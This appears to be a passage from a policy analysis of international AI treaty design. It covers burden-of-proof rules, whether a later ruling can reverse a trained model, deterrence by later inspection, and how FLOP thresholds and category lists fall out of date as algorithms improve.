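Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. Critics therefore argue that a rule requiring such proof would ban every model it covered, and that calling it a ban would be more honest. In the calculation, the rule would block all 990 legitimate runs along with every prohibited one. It would prevent six escapes, so it would be justified only if each escape did more harm than blocking 165 legitimate runs.

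The critics are right about a rule that requires proof of safety in general. Some supporters would accept that result, and Scher and colleagues openly want to halt large training runs. But a treaty can require narrower proof. The London Protocol, for example, does not require a port to prove that its mud is harmless. The drug company might have to show that it used only protein data, that the run stayed within its declared size and that the finished model fails tests of general ability.

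Developers can sometimes produce evidence that they do not produce now. Epoch AI found that only 2.3 per cent of the biology models it surveyed came with a report of a test for dangerous abilities, although such tests have become standard for the leading language models. If a permit required such a report, almost every biology model in the survey would fail on its published record. Many developers could presumably run a test if they had to, but universities build most of these models and might struggle to pay for one.

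Narrower requirements may miss the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that limits on FLOP or test scores may not fully capture aims such as preventing harmful abilities. A company could satisfy every condition and still produce a dangerous model. So the objection does not defeat every reversed burden, but drafters still face a difficult choice between a standard nobody can meet and one only loosely related to safety.

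### Can a later ruling undo a trained model?

A tribunal can order a state to lift an import ban, but it can't undo the publication of a model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run or retrain a copy. Epoch AI found that developers had released the weights of about 23 per cent of biology models.

Many companies keep their weights private, so a tribunal could order them to delete a model. But inspectors could not easily rule out a hidden copy, because a trained model takes up little space compared with the chips that produced it.

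Another reply is that the threat of punishment may deter violations even if it cannot reverse them. Baker and colleagues suggest securely storing the programs that operators run, so that inspectors can re-examine them when their methods improve. A company planning a violation over several years would then have to worry about future inspection methods as well as current ones. Deterrence works less well if the company expects the finished model to be worth more than any penalty, or if its own government wants the model.

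A treaty could also let a panel pause a run while it considers a complaint. That would answer much of the objection, but it would make the after-the-fact defence more like a permit system. Rival states could use weak complaints to delay each other's companies, so the treaty would need to set a minimum level of evidence for a pause and a short deadline for a ruling.

The objection applies even more strongly to the cheaper-training project, since a new method may take only a few pages to describe. But requiring prior approval doesn't solve the problem if the laboratory is too small to find. For research on that scale, threatening punishment after discovery may be the best a treaty can do.

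### Do lists fall behind the technology?

A closed list and a numerical threshold both go out of date, the list by becoming too strict and the threshold by becoming too lenient. If someone invents a kind of medical model that does not fit the list, the ban applies to it until the members add it. A FLOP threshold allows more capable models over time, because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Whether members can correct either in time depends on the treaty's amendment rules.

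MIRI's slower estimate of algorithmic progress is a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a developer could match the drug-discovery model with 10^23 FLOP after one year and escape the presumption. At the faster estimate, a 60-fold gain each year, that would take about three months. The second invented project alone could have the same effect, because the drug-discovery run would need only about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP if the 3.5-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues measured in small models also held for large ones.

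The categories may also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training a model and running it may stop being reliable, because developers can increasingly improve results by giving a finished model more computing power. A list that restricted only training would then miss an important source of new abilities, as would chip monitors designed to detect training.

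Baker and colleagues doubt that the usual answer, having members update the rules, can work indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. Lowering the threshold would also bring many more harmless projects under the presumption. If members cut the 10^23 FLOP limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep pace with the slower estimate, it would be about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP after four years, which a single H100 could reach in two weeks.
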